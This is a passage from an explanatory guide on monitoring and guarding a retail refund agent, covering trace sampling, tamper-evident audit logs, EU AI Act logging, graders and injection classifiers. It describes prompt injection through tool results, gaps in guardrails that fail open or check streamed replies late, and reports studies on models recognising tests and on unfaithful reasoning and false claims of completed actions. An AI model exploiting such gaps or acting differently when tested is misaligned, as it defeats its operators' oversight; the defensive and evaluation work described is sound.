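Because the rule keeps a larger share of the runs in which something happened, a rate calculated directly from the kept runs will usually be wrong. Weighting each kept run by 1 divided by its chance of being kept, as in the last column of the table, corrects for this. A run from the 5% sample counts as 20, since it represents itself and 19 others that the retailer discarded. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

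Suppose a grader finds a wrong statement about the refund policy in 200 of the 4,000 runs the retailer kept automatically and in 3 of the 300 sampled runs.

estimated total = 200 × 1 + 3 × 20 = 260 runs, or 2.6% of 10,000

Without weights, the result would be 203 out of 4,300, or 4.7%, nearly twice as high. The weighted figure is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 3.7%, because 60 of the 260 runs come from only three observations. Even if the grader had found no wrong statements in the sampled runs, up to about 60 of the 6,000 could still contain one.

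Each trace should record the sampling rate that applied when the retailer kept it. If someone raises the random sample from 5% to 10% mid-month, an analyst who doesn't know about the change will double-count part of the data.

### Audit records

The retailer should keep an audit record of every consequential action, separate from the traces that engineers use for debugging, and never sample it. An engineer can investigate why answers have become slower with a few hundred traces, but a finance manager trying to find out where $12,000 went needs a record of every refund. Each audit record needs to include the action, the amount, the account, the permissions, any approval and the receipt, but not the conversation. The harness should write it directly to a separate store, since monitoring software often drops spans when traffic is heavy.

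Audit records also need protection against alteration, including by the retailer's own staff. The simplest protection is storage where the harness can add records but nobody can edit or delete them for a set period. A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different hash. Each new record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone later changes a $400 refund to $40, the hash of that record no longer matches the copy in the next one, and they would have to recompute the hashes in every later record to hide the change. An administrator with full control could do that, so the retailer should regularly send the latest hash to someone whom that administrator doesn't control, such as its auditor.

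In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the software company Algen.AI, argue that ordinary monitoring data are neither durable nor cryptographically verified. Their proposed product adds traces and guardrail results to a hashed ledger, which it matches to articles of the EU's AI law. The law's logging articles do not mention hashes, so a company can't assume that the law requires such a ledger or that having one is enough. A hash also shows only that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it, so it can't detect an amount that the harness recorded wrongly.

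Deleting a customer's message breaks any hash chain that includes it. The retailer can avoid this by putting only the message's hash in the chain and keeping the message elsewhere. It should add a random value to the message before computing the hash and store that value with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess a short text such as an email address, compute its hash and check for a match, even after the retailer deleted the original.

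### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for listed uses such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits (Annex III). The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system (or have it developed) and offer it or put it into use under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

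- **Article 12.** A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those fields include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.
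- **Article 19.** Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the rule.
- **Article 26.** Deployers must do the same with the logs that they control, again for at least six months, under paragraph 6 in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. It left the three articles unchanged. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

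A high-risk system on the market or in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company that often changes its agent's model and tools should not rely on this exemption for long.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples for one part of Annex III. It counts scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan as high-risk, but not handling complaints after a loan decision. A refund agent's work is close to checking whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay, which also falls outside that part of the list. This could change if the retailer began to offer payment in installments and let the agent judge who can afford it.

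### How long to keep each record

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and it sets no general number of days. It already applies to the data of the retailer's European customers, whether or not the agent is high-risk. The AI Act's six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to the refund agent, but the retailer still has to justify how long it keeps each conversation.

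For high-risk systems, the six-month minimums for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. Article 12 requires logging of relevant events but does not mention full conversations. A company could plausibly keep event logs for six months and delete most messages sooner, though regulators have not yet ruled on this.

The retailer might choose these illustrative periods:

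| Record | Runs | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted messages and tool results | All | 30 days | Most complaints arrive within a month |
| Redacted messages and tool results | The 4,300 selected runs | 6 months | Disputes and slow investigations |
| Counts, costs and durations without customer identifiers | All | 13 months | Comparison with the same month a year earlier |
| Audit records | Every refund, email and approval | As long as accounting rules require, often several years | Audits and legal claims |

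Automatic deletion needs to allow exceptions for individual records. If a customer sues over a refund, the retailer may have to preserve the conversation past its deletion date. The 2026 amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data, but only for the systems it supervises directly, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

Deletion also has to cover every copy. When an engineer copies the kettle conversation into a set of test cases, the six-month limit does not automatically apply to the copy, and the customer's complaint may still be on a laptop a year later. The retailer should replace her details before copying the conversation, or set a deletion date for the test set.

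## Judging the quality of live runs from their records

The stored traces let the retailer reconstruct any run that a customer complains about. But most of its 10,000 monthly conversations end without a complaint, and some of those contain mistakes too. To find out how many, the retailer needs graders, which are rules, models or people that score recorded runs. Customers can also serve as graders through what they write and do afterward.

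| Grader | What it works from | Likely result for the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields in the trace and in other databases | Pass, if the rule only compares the refund with the order the agent looked up |
| Second language model | The conversation, the tool calls and written criteria | Fail, because the complaint is about a grinder |
| Expert reviewer | The same record, plus the company's systems and their own experience | Fail, with the mistake traced to the lookup tool |
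| Customer | The money that arrives | A complaint about the missing $45, or silence |

A fixed rule takes so little compute that it can run on every conversation, and it gives the same result each time. Anthropic lists brittleness among the weaknesses of such rules. For example, a rule that looks for the word "refunded" will fail a message that says the money is on its way. To catch the kettle refund, a rule could flag every case where the customer has several recent orders but the lookup returned only one. But people probably won't think of that rule until after the first such refund.

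A model grader reads the trace and applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a rubric for customer-service agents. The grader receives the company's policy, the conversation and, where available, the results of a rule-based check on the tool calls. Among other things, it scores the agent from 1 to 5 on following the prescribed steps in order and on giving the tools correct inputs. It also marks false success as yes or no, choosing yes only if the agent claimed to have taken an action without an earlier successful tool call.

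Under the same rubric, the grader judges the agent only on information the agent could see. That is fair to the agent, but the lookup tool hid the grinder order. The retailer should therefore add a separate question about whether the customer got the right refund. Otherwise, the grader may rate a run as good despite a fault in the retailer's tools.

Expert reviewers can find the other order and ask a colleague what the policy means, but they are slow. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewers took about 24 to 36 minutes for each retail or telecom case, partly because they compared the call with a text version and an ideal version. At 30 minutes each, the retailer's conversations would take 5,000 hours a month to review, which is the work of about 30 full-time employees.

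Customers give some signals without being asked, such as a thumbs-down, a request to speak to a person or a reply like "no, the other order". Few do this, and hardly anyone complains about a refund they weren't entitled to.

### The result and the path

A grader can check either the result of a run, here the refund and the closing message, or the path of tool calls and messages that led to it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a model grader to check the path in retail and airline runs from a customer-service benchmark. Of the runs the benchmark counted as successes, 27% to 78% contained at least one violation, depending on the agent's model and the type of task. Typical violations were misstating the policy and making up a price. In retail, the success rate of the best agent, which used GPT-5, fell from 79% to 58% when violations counted as failures, and the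 other two models swapped ranks.

The researchers then read all 131 airline successes that the grader had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags. This check could not find violations that the grader missed, so the true share of successes with violations may be higher.

Grading each step of a run can also flag trivial faults. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and grades traces against them. In one airline run, the agent correctly canceled two of a customer's seven reservations. The benchmark gave it full marks, but the grading tool gave it 85 out of 100. The tool found that the agent had never checked whether the cancellations went through, which could matter if one of the agent's tools fails without reporting an error. But the 85 came from the style rules, which the agent had broken by remarking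 that the new itinerary made more sense. A retailer should score wrong refunds and wrong phrasing separately, so that phrasing errors don't obscure refund errors.

Even a grader that judges only an agent's final result is more accurate when it sees the steps that led there. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on recordings of agents operating phones. Showing a grader up to 48 screenshots from the whole run, instead of only the last one, raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

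Side effects, such as an extra order that nobody asked for, are harder to detect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how well language models found them in web-agent runs that experts had labeled. The models' F1 scores were 27% to 34%, where 100% means finding every case with no false alarms. Only 19 runs had side effects, so these scores are rough estimates. The retailer can make detection easier by using a rule to list every write action in the trace, so that the grader only has to decide whether the customer asked for each one.

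### How often model graders agree with people

Model-based graders agree fairly well with people on whether an agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues had people label 931 runs of phone agents, and the best grader matched the final label on 90.9% of them, about as often as two people agreed before discussing their differences (88.4%). Switching the model behind a grader changed its accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *iOSWorld* (2026) found 89% agreement on 128 runs of another phone agent.

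Such percentages can mislead when most runs get the same label. If 10 of the retailer's 10,000 runs contain an unauthorized refund, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time and catches none of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

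A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa can be low even when two graders agree on most traces. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a model grader on 1,917 traces. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers as supported by the tool results, the model accepted 6.4%, and the two agreed on 77.6% of the traces. Two graders that accepted those shares at random would agree on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 75.4%, so kappa is only 0.09.

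Kappa for task success was 0.77 in *iOSWorld* and 0.68 in *ToolTurns* (2026), which tested agents in longer conversations. *ToolTurns* reported only 0.53 for dialogue quality. The highest values, 0.84 to 0.92, come from *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which gave the grader written notes for each task and had it judge one subgoal at a time. The studies used different tasks, so the notes may not explain the whole difference, but narrow questions with written answers are a sensible place to start.

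Agreement breaks down on rare violations and safety. For coding agents, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that one grader had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but about zero on two other violations. This is partly because a few disagreements about rare cases can sharply lower kappa, but the disagreements were also concentrated in very long runs. Singh and colleagues found that people and model graders gave similar average scores for efficiency. For the safety of irreversible actions, people's scores were four to six times as high as the models' in telecom and 1.2 to 1.8 times as high in retail. These are averages over many conversations, so they don't show whether people or models were right in any one case. A refund is hard to reverse, so the retailer should have people check the part of the rubric that covers irreversible actions.

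Model graders also tend to make certain mistakes. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists preferring longer runs and missing wrong tool inputs, and tests for them by damaging a good run and asking the grader to choose between the original and the damaged version. The retailer can do the same by replacing the grinder's order number with the kettle's in a correct run.

### Correcting the pass rate

A biased grader is still useful if the retailer knows how biased it is. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers label 200 randomly chosen runs and the model grader scores the same runs.

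| Reviewers' label | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good (154 runs) | 146 | 8 |
| Bad (46 runs) | 14 | 32 |

The grader's sensitivity *s* is the share of good runs that it passes, 146/154 or 0.95. Its specificity *c* is the share of bad runs that it fails, 32/46 or 0.70, so its miss rate is 30%. If *t* is the true share of good runs, the pass rate *q* that the retailer observes is made up of good runs correctly passed and bad runs wrongly passed:

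*q* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If the grader passes 80% of the month's runs, the true share of good runs is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The 8,000 passes include about 690 bad runs, and the 2,000 failures include about 380 good ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

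*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw pass rate overstates the quality of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. For this grader, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out when the agent's true success rate is 86%. An agent that got 95% of its runs right would show a pass rate of only 92%.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty, which here yields a 95% interval of about 70% to 83%. Grading more runs would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The labels alone give a rate of 154/200, also 77%, with a similar interval, so the grader adds almost nothing to that month's estimate. It is more useful later, when the retailer can correct new pass rates without labeling another 200 runs. It also picks out individual runs for people to read.

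Reusing *s* and *c* works only while they stay the same, and they can change with the model being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

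The retailer could make the same mistake, although its agent handles refunds rather than exam questions. Suppose a new version of the agent writes more convincing messages, and the grader's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The true rate stays at 77%, but the pass rate rises to 85%. The old correction adjusts that to 84%, so the retailer would report a false seven-point improvement.

Fiedler recommends reporting *s* + *c* − 1 for each model, with its uncertainty. The value is 1 for a perfect grader, and the correction becomes useless as the value approaches 0. In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ usually did better. It starts with the pass rate from human labels for the version being evaluated, then adjusts it by a fraction of the gap between the grader's pass rate on all runs and its pass rate on the labeled ones. If the grader is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the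 human labels. PPI++ still exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology, and it needs new human labels for every version.

### How companies graded their agents in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied developers' practices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which described agents in production or pilot use.

Human evaluation was the most common method, used for 23 agents (74%), followed by model graders at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Only 31 respondents answered the question. They could choose several methods, and 39% of the agents used both human evaluation and model graders. The 74% therefore includes every agent that people check, often alongside another method, although the paper's summary describes these agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation.

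Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Some of the teams that wanted a benchmark faced months of collecting and labeling data, and others had clients whose tools and rules differed too much for one set of tasks. In insurance, a team might learn how well an agent did only much later, through a financial loss or a delayed approval.

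All the interviewed teams that used model graders also used human reviewers. Experts checked the responses the grader was least confident about, plus a random sample of the rest. The retailer could do the same, and it should include the random sample because otherwise nobody would see the mistakes the grader makes confidently.

The survey is a better guide to what teams do than to how many do it. Pan and colleagues started from their own professional network, distributed the survey through events and social media, and interviewed teams mostly in the Americas. The data cover April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and practice may have changed a good deal since. Many of the agents also worked under close supervision, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in. About half served the company's own employees. Human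 evaluation is easier to arrange for such agents than for one that sends refunds to customers.

### From scores to alerts

Monitoring software can plot the pass rate like any other metric and alert an engineer when it falls. Grafana Labs, which sells such software, describes this setup in *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026) and warns that ready-made graders for qualities like helpfulness can be unreliable. The company's *Set up and monitor online evaluation* suggests reviewing a new grader's results before adding alerts.

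The threshold has to allow for chance variation. The refund agent handles about 330 conversations a day, and if 80% normally pass, the daily pass rate will vary by about four points in either direction. An alert set at 75% would go off by chance about once every three months.

The grader's errors also make real changes look smaller. With *s* + *c* − 1 at 0.65, a ten-point drop in true quality lowers the measured pass rate by 6.5 points, which would still probably trigger the alert on the first day. A three-point drop lowers it by about two points, and the retailer would need a week or more of data to notice.

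Rare and expensive failures, such as a refund issued without a required approval, should trigger an alert every time, even if the day's pass rate is excellent.

### Turning failures into tests

A list of 50 failed runs is hard to act on until somebody groups them by cause. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues divide faults within a single agent into reasoning, action, memory and security. These categories help with a first sort, but an engineer needs narrower ones, such as "lookup returned one of several orders". A reviewer can usually find the right group by locating the first faulty step in the trace.

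Each important group should then become a regression test, a task the agent must keep passing after every change. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and writing them so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

For the kettle refund, the test could pair a message about a cracked grinder with a fake order database that contains both orders. The agent passes if it refunds $85 for the grinder or asks which item the customer means. In a second test, the lookup still returns only the kettle, and the agent has to ask or hand the case to a person. In a third test, the customer really does have a broken kettle. Without this test, an agent that always refunds the more expensive order would look fine.

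The retailer should run each test several times, because an agent that passes a test 75% of the time will pass three times in a row only 42% of the time. In Cao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time on average but succeeded on all four attempts in only 58% of tasks. Teams can also make passing these tests a condition for release, so that a change to the instructions goes live only if the old failures stay fixed.

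### After a model or prompt update

If the pass rate falls from 80% to 74% in the week after an update, the agent may have become worse. But the provider may also have changed the model the grader uses, or customers may have brought harder cases.

To check the grader, the retailer can rerun it on the 200 labeled runs, provided it has redacted them and is still allowed to keep them. Those runs haven't changed, so a clear shift in the scores points to a change in the grader. To rule out a change in the cases, the retailer can send half of the customers to the old version and half to the new one over the same days. Pan and colleagues describe teams that kept older models running because newer ones broke their workflows, so running two versions at once may not be very unusual.

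With 5,000 conversations for each version, the comparison can detect a difference of about 2.4 points in the true rate if the grader is equally accurate on both. Fiedler's results show that this assumption needs checking, so reviewers should label a new sample from each version before anyone trusts the comparison.

### Written reasoning and awareness of tests

A grader could also read the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse.

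Stated plans are not reliable either. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, but never called the tool. Graders may not need the reasoning anyway, since the most accurate grader in Wang and colleagues' phone tests saw only the task, the actions and the screenshots. The retailer should therefore grade the agent on what it did and leave the reasoning for investigators to read.

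Tests before release have a different weakness, because models can often tell them from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't prove that models behave differently when they recognize a test, but if the retailer's agent does, it could follow the refund policy more carefully in tests than with customers.

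Simulated customers can distort results too. Cao and colleagues found that the program playing the customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. Some of those runs counted as successes by accident. Tests built from redacted live conversations are more realistic, but the retailer should still give a new version to a small share of customers and grade those runs before releasing it to everyone.

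## Checks on what goes into the agent and what comes out

The kettle refund passed two checks on text, one for manipulation in the customer's message and one for a mismatch between the closing message and the receipt. Each check detects one kind of problem and passes everything else, so the retailer has to know what each one covers and what it tends to miss.

### Input checks

Many input checks are classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. They usually give a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the harness acts. The table shows how the common types of check apply to the refund agent. Most of these types appear in OpenAI's guide to building agents.

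| Check | What it examines | Possible decisions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance classifier | Customer's message | Continue, or say that the agent can't help | Turns away a complaint that opens with a long story about a birthday |
| Safety classifier | Customer's message | Allow, block or transfer to an employee | Misses a reworded attack, or stops a harmless message that resembles one |
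| Hidden-instruction detector | Attachments, web pages, tool results | Pass on, remove text or stop the run | Never sees the text, because it runs only on the chat |
| Personal data filter | Customer's message | Replace the data or block the message | Misses an oddly formatted card number, or removes an order number |
| Moderation | Customer's message | Allow, warn or block | Stops an angry customer with a valid complaint |
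| Fixed rule | Length, file type, listed words | Accept or reject | Rejects a long, honest complaint |

Safety classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, which are texts that try to override the company's instructions. An injection can also arrive in text the agent reads while working, such as an attached invoice or the delivery note on an order. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, says that input checks run only on the user's initial input. To check an invoice or a lookup result, a company has to attach a separate check to the tool that returns it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also recommends extracting only specific fields from outside text, such as a date or an order number, so that less free text reaches later steps, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

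Databricks, a data and AI software company, lets companies either redact personal data or block messages that contain it. The refund agent should redact, because blocking would turn a customer away for typing her card number, as customers often do when asking for a refund.

Fixed rules work well for simple limits, such as a cap on message length to control model costs. Lists of suspicious words are much less effective at detecting attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included such a list in its tests of injection detectors. The list caught only 3.5% of attacks, yet it flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts about security and related topics.

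### Output checks

| Check | What it examines | Possible decisions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Output meant for another program | Accept, reject or ask the model again | Accepts a well-formed wrong value, such as the kettle's order number |
| Comparison with sources | Reply, plus policy or order records | Send, rewrite or transfer | Passes a reply that omits an exception |
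| Private data removal | Reply | Mask the data or block the reply | Misses unusual formats |
| Moderation | Reply | Send or block | Passes a polite reply that is false |

One line of code can compare a reply with a receipt, but comparing a reply with a policy requires a judgment about meaning. In an example from NVIDIA, a shopping assistant tells a customer she can return her sneakers within 30 days, although the policy might exclude shoes with signs of wear. The 30-day limit is correct, so a check that only confirms that each statement has support could pass the reply. The check should also test whether any exception in the policy applies to this customer.

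OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that searches a company's documents for passages related to a reply, then has a model judge whether they contradict or fail to support it. OpenAI tested it on 300 statements, half of them wrong, using three companies' financial filings as the source. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the wrong statements, between 73% and 81% of the flags were correct, depending on the model. The check was slow, taking a median of 7 to 34 seconds. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

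Filters that match fixed patterns are fast but easy to get past by accident. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested one that looked for personal data and unauthorized promises. It missed a bank account number in lowercase, a card number with dots between the digits, and a promise that the customer would be "fully reimbursed", a phrase that was not on its list. On examples the testers designed to be difficult, the filter caught 69% of violations, and 73% of its blocks were correct.

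An output check on the closing message comes too late to stop a refund, which requires a check on the tool call itself.

### What a wrong answer cost Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when a company doesn't catch a chatbot reply that contradicts its policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the application.

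Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

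Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision, and the sum is small. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks, and Air Canada's staff spent months exchanging emails with Moffatt. The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The decision also mentions no check of the chatbot's answers. Comparing its answer to Moffatt with the page it linked to would probably have revealed the contradiction.

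### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check has to finish before the agent starts, while a parallel check runs as the agent works, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it. OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks in parallel by default, but OpenAI warns that the agent may have run tools by the time a check finds a problem. In the first version of the kettle run, the harness sent the refund 4.4 seconds after the start, and the payment system confirmed it 0.6 seconds later. A parallel check that took five seconds would have found an attack only as the refund went through.

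OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks where starting the agent is too costly or risky. The retailer could also let the agent look up orders while the check runs, but hold every refund and email until it passes. According to the same page, input checks cover only the first agent in a chain, and output checks cover only the one that writes the final answer. If the refund agent hands a lookup to another agent, neither check covers the text that passes between them.

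Output checks have a similar problem when the reply is streamed, meaning that the customer sees the words as the model produces them. According to OpenAI's *Streaming output*, content that breaks the rules may appear briefly before the check stops it. Some products check the reply in chunks:

- NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes a check that by default shows each chunk first and examines it afterward. A setting reverses the order. Each check also receives the end of the previous chunk, so that a sentence split between two chunks is easier to judge.
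- In AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's cloud business describes the opposite default, which holds back each chunk until the check has finished. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks.

However, checking a reply in chunks can give the wrong result. In the reply "We'll refund the full $85 for your coffee grinder once we receive a photo", the first 50 characters end just before the condition, so a check on that chunk alone could block a correct answer. In other replies, the first chunk looks fine and the false promise comes later, when the customer has read half the reply. The refund agent's replies are short and take a second or two to produce, so the retailer should check the whole reply before sending any of it.

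A check can also fail to produce an answer. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a request goes through by default if the check crashes, which OpenAI calls "fail-safe" mode. OpenAI's document check also returns "not flagged" when its model's output is malformed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found that classifiers that reason in writing can run out of tokens before they decide, and that guardrails built on them then let attacks through. For anything that leads to a refund, the retailer should choose the stricter setting, which stops the request if the check crashes. An order lookup can probably go ahead without the check.

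### Eight attacks and a hundred innocent customers

Suppose that 10 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations are attacks, and that a safety classifier catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. (These figures are illustrative.) It flags 8 attacks and about 100 innocent customers, so only 7% of its flags are correct. The share of correct flags is called precision:

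precision = (*a* × *c*) / (*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. With *a* at 0.001, precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or about 7%. If half of the conversations were attacks, the same classifier would have 99% precision.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven published evaluations of detectors that search agents' traces for signs of hijacking or abnormal behavior. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. By the paper's calculation, one of its own detectors would raise 12 false alerts for every correct one at a 2% attack rate.

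Checks on policy statements have the same problem. When the default model in OpenAI's document check caught 80% of wrong statements, it also flagged about 19% of acceptable ones. In the earlier example, 260 of the retailer's 10,000 runs contained a wrong statement about the refund policy. At the same error rates, the check would catch 208 of those runs and stop nearly 1,900 good ones.

The harm from false flags depends on what the harness does with them. If it refuses service, it wrongly turns away 100 customers a month. If it transfers the flagged conversations to an employee, that person reviews 108 cases a month, or fewer than four a day, which takes about five and a half hours a month at three minutes each. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier, returns a category and a confidence level so that a company can automatically block the clearest cases and send doubtful ones to a larger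 classifier or a person.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and stops more innocent customers. For the refund agent, the options might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

| Threshold | Attacks caught, out of 10 | Innocent customers stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

If each false block costs $5 of an employee's time, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 costs $450 and stops three more attacks, or $150 per attack. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 costs another $2,000 and stops one more attack. Because the agent can refund at most $200 at a time, 0.80 seems reasonable. Going down to 0.50 seems reasonable only if an attack could do something worse than obtain one refund, such as expose other customers' addresses.

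Some errors remain at almost any threshold. When Shire and Kim lowered the threshold of ProtectAI's detector from 0.5 to 0.002, the catch rate rose from 86% to 91%, but the share of difficult harmless prompts that it blocked rose from 22% to 32%. With a detector they trained themselves, 63% of the difficult harmless prompts scored below 0.1 and 32% scored above 0.9, so even a very high threshold would have spared few of the second group.

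### What tests of current classifiers have found

Shire and Kim tested four detectors that companies can download, at their default settings:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |

Llama Guard is a general safety classifier, so its low catch rate for injections is not very surprising. The harmless prompts discuss topics such as security or instructions to models, which most customers asking for a refund don't mention. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained blocked 31% of difficult harmless prompts from public collections but only 1.2% of ordinary ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which used a different set of harmless prompts, reports false alarm rates of 0.6% for PromptGuard, 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation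 tool.

A false-block rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless messages used to measure it. The retailer should measure its own rate on a few thousand past conversations, including awkward ones such as "ignore my last message, that was the wrong order".

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and singled out PolyGuard-8B for its low error rates on prompts. The model missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.1% of safe ones. If the retailer's customers sent prompts as hard to judge as those in the test, the model would wrongly block about 900 a month.

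Small classifiers add little delay. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had median times of 14 to 72 milliseconds. The fastest was the smallest, which the paper introduces. NVIDIA reports that adding a first guardrail to its own example added about half a second and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Asking one classifier several questions in the same request can save time, but Delaunay found that this changes the answers on some models, so a company should test the questions in the combination it will use.

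### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check inputs and another to score the output at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

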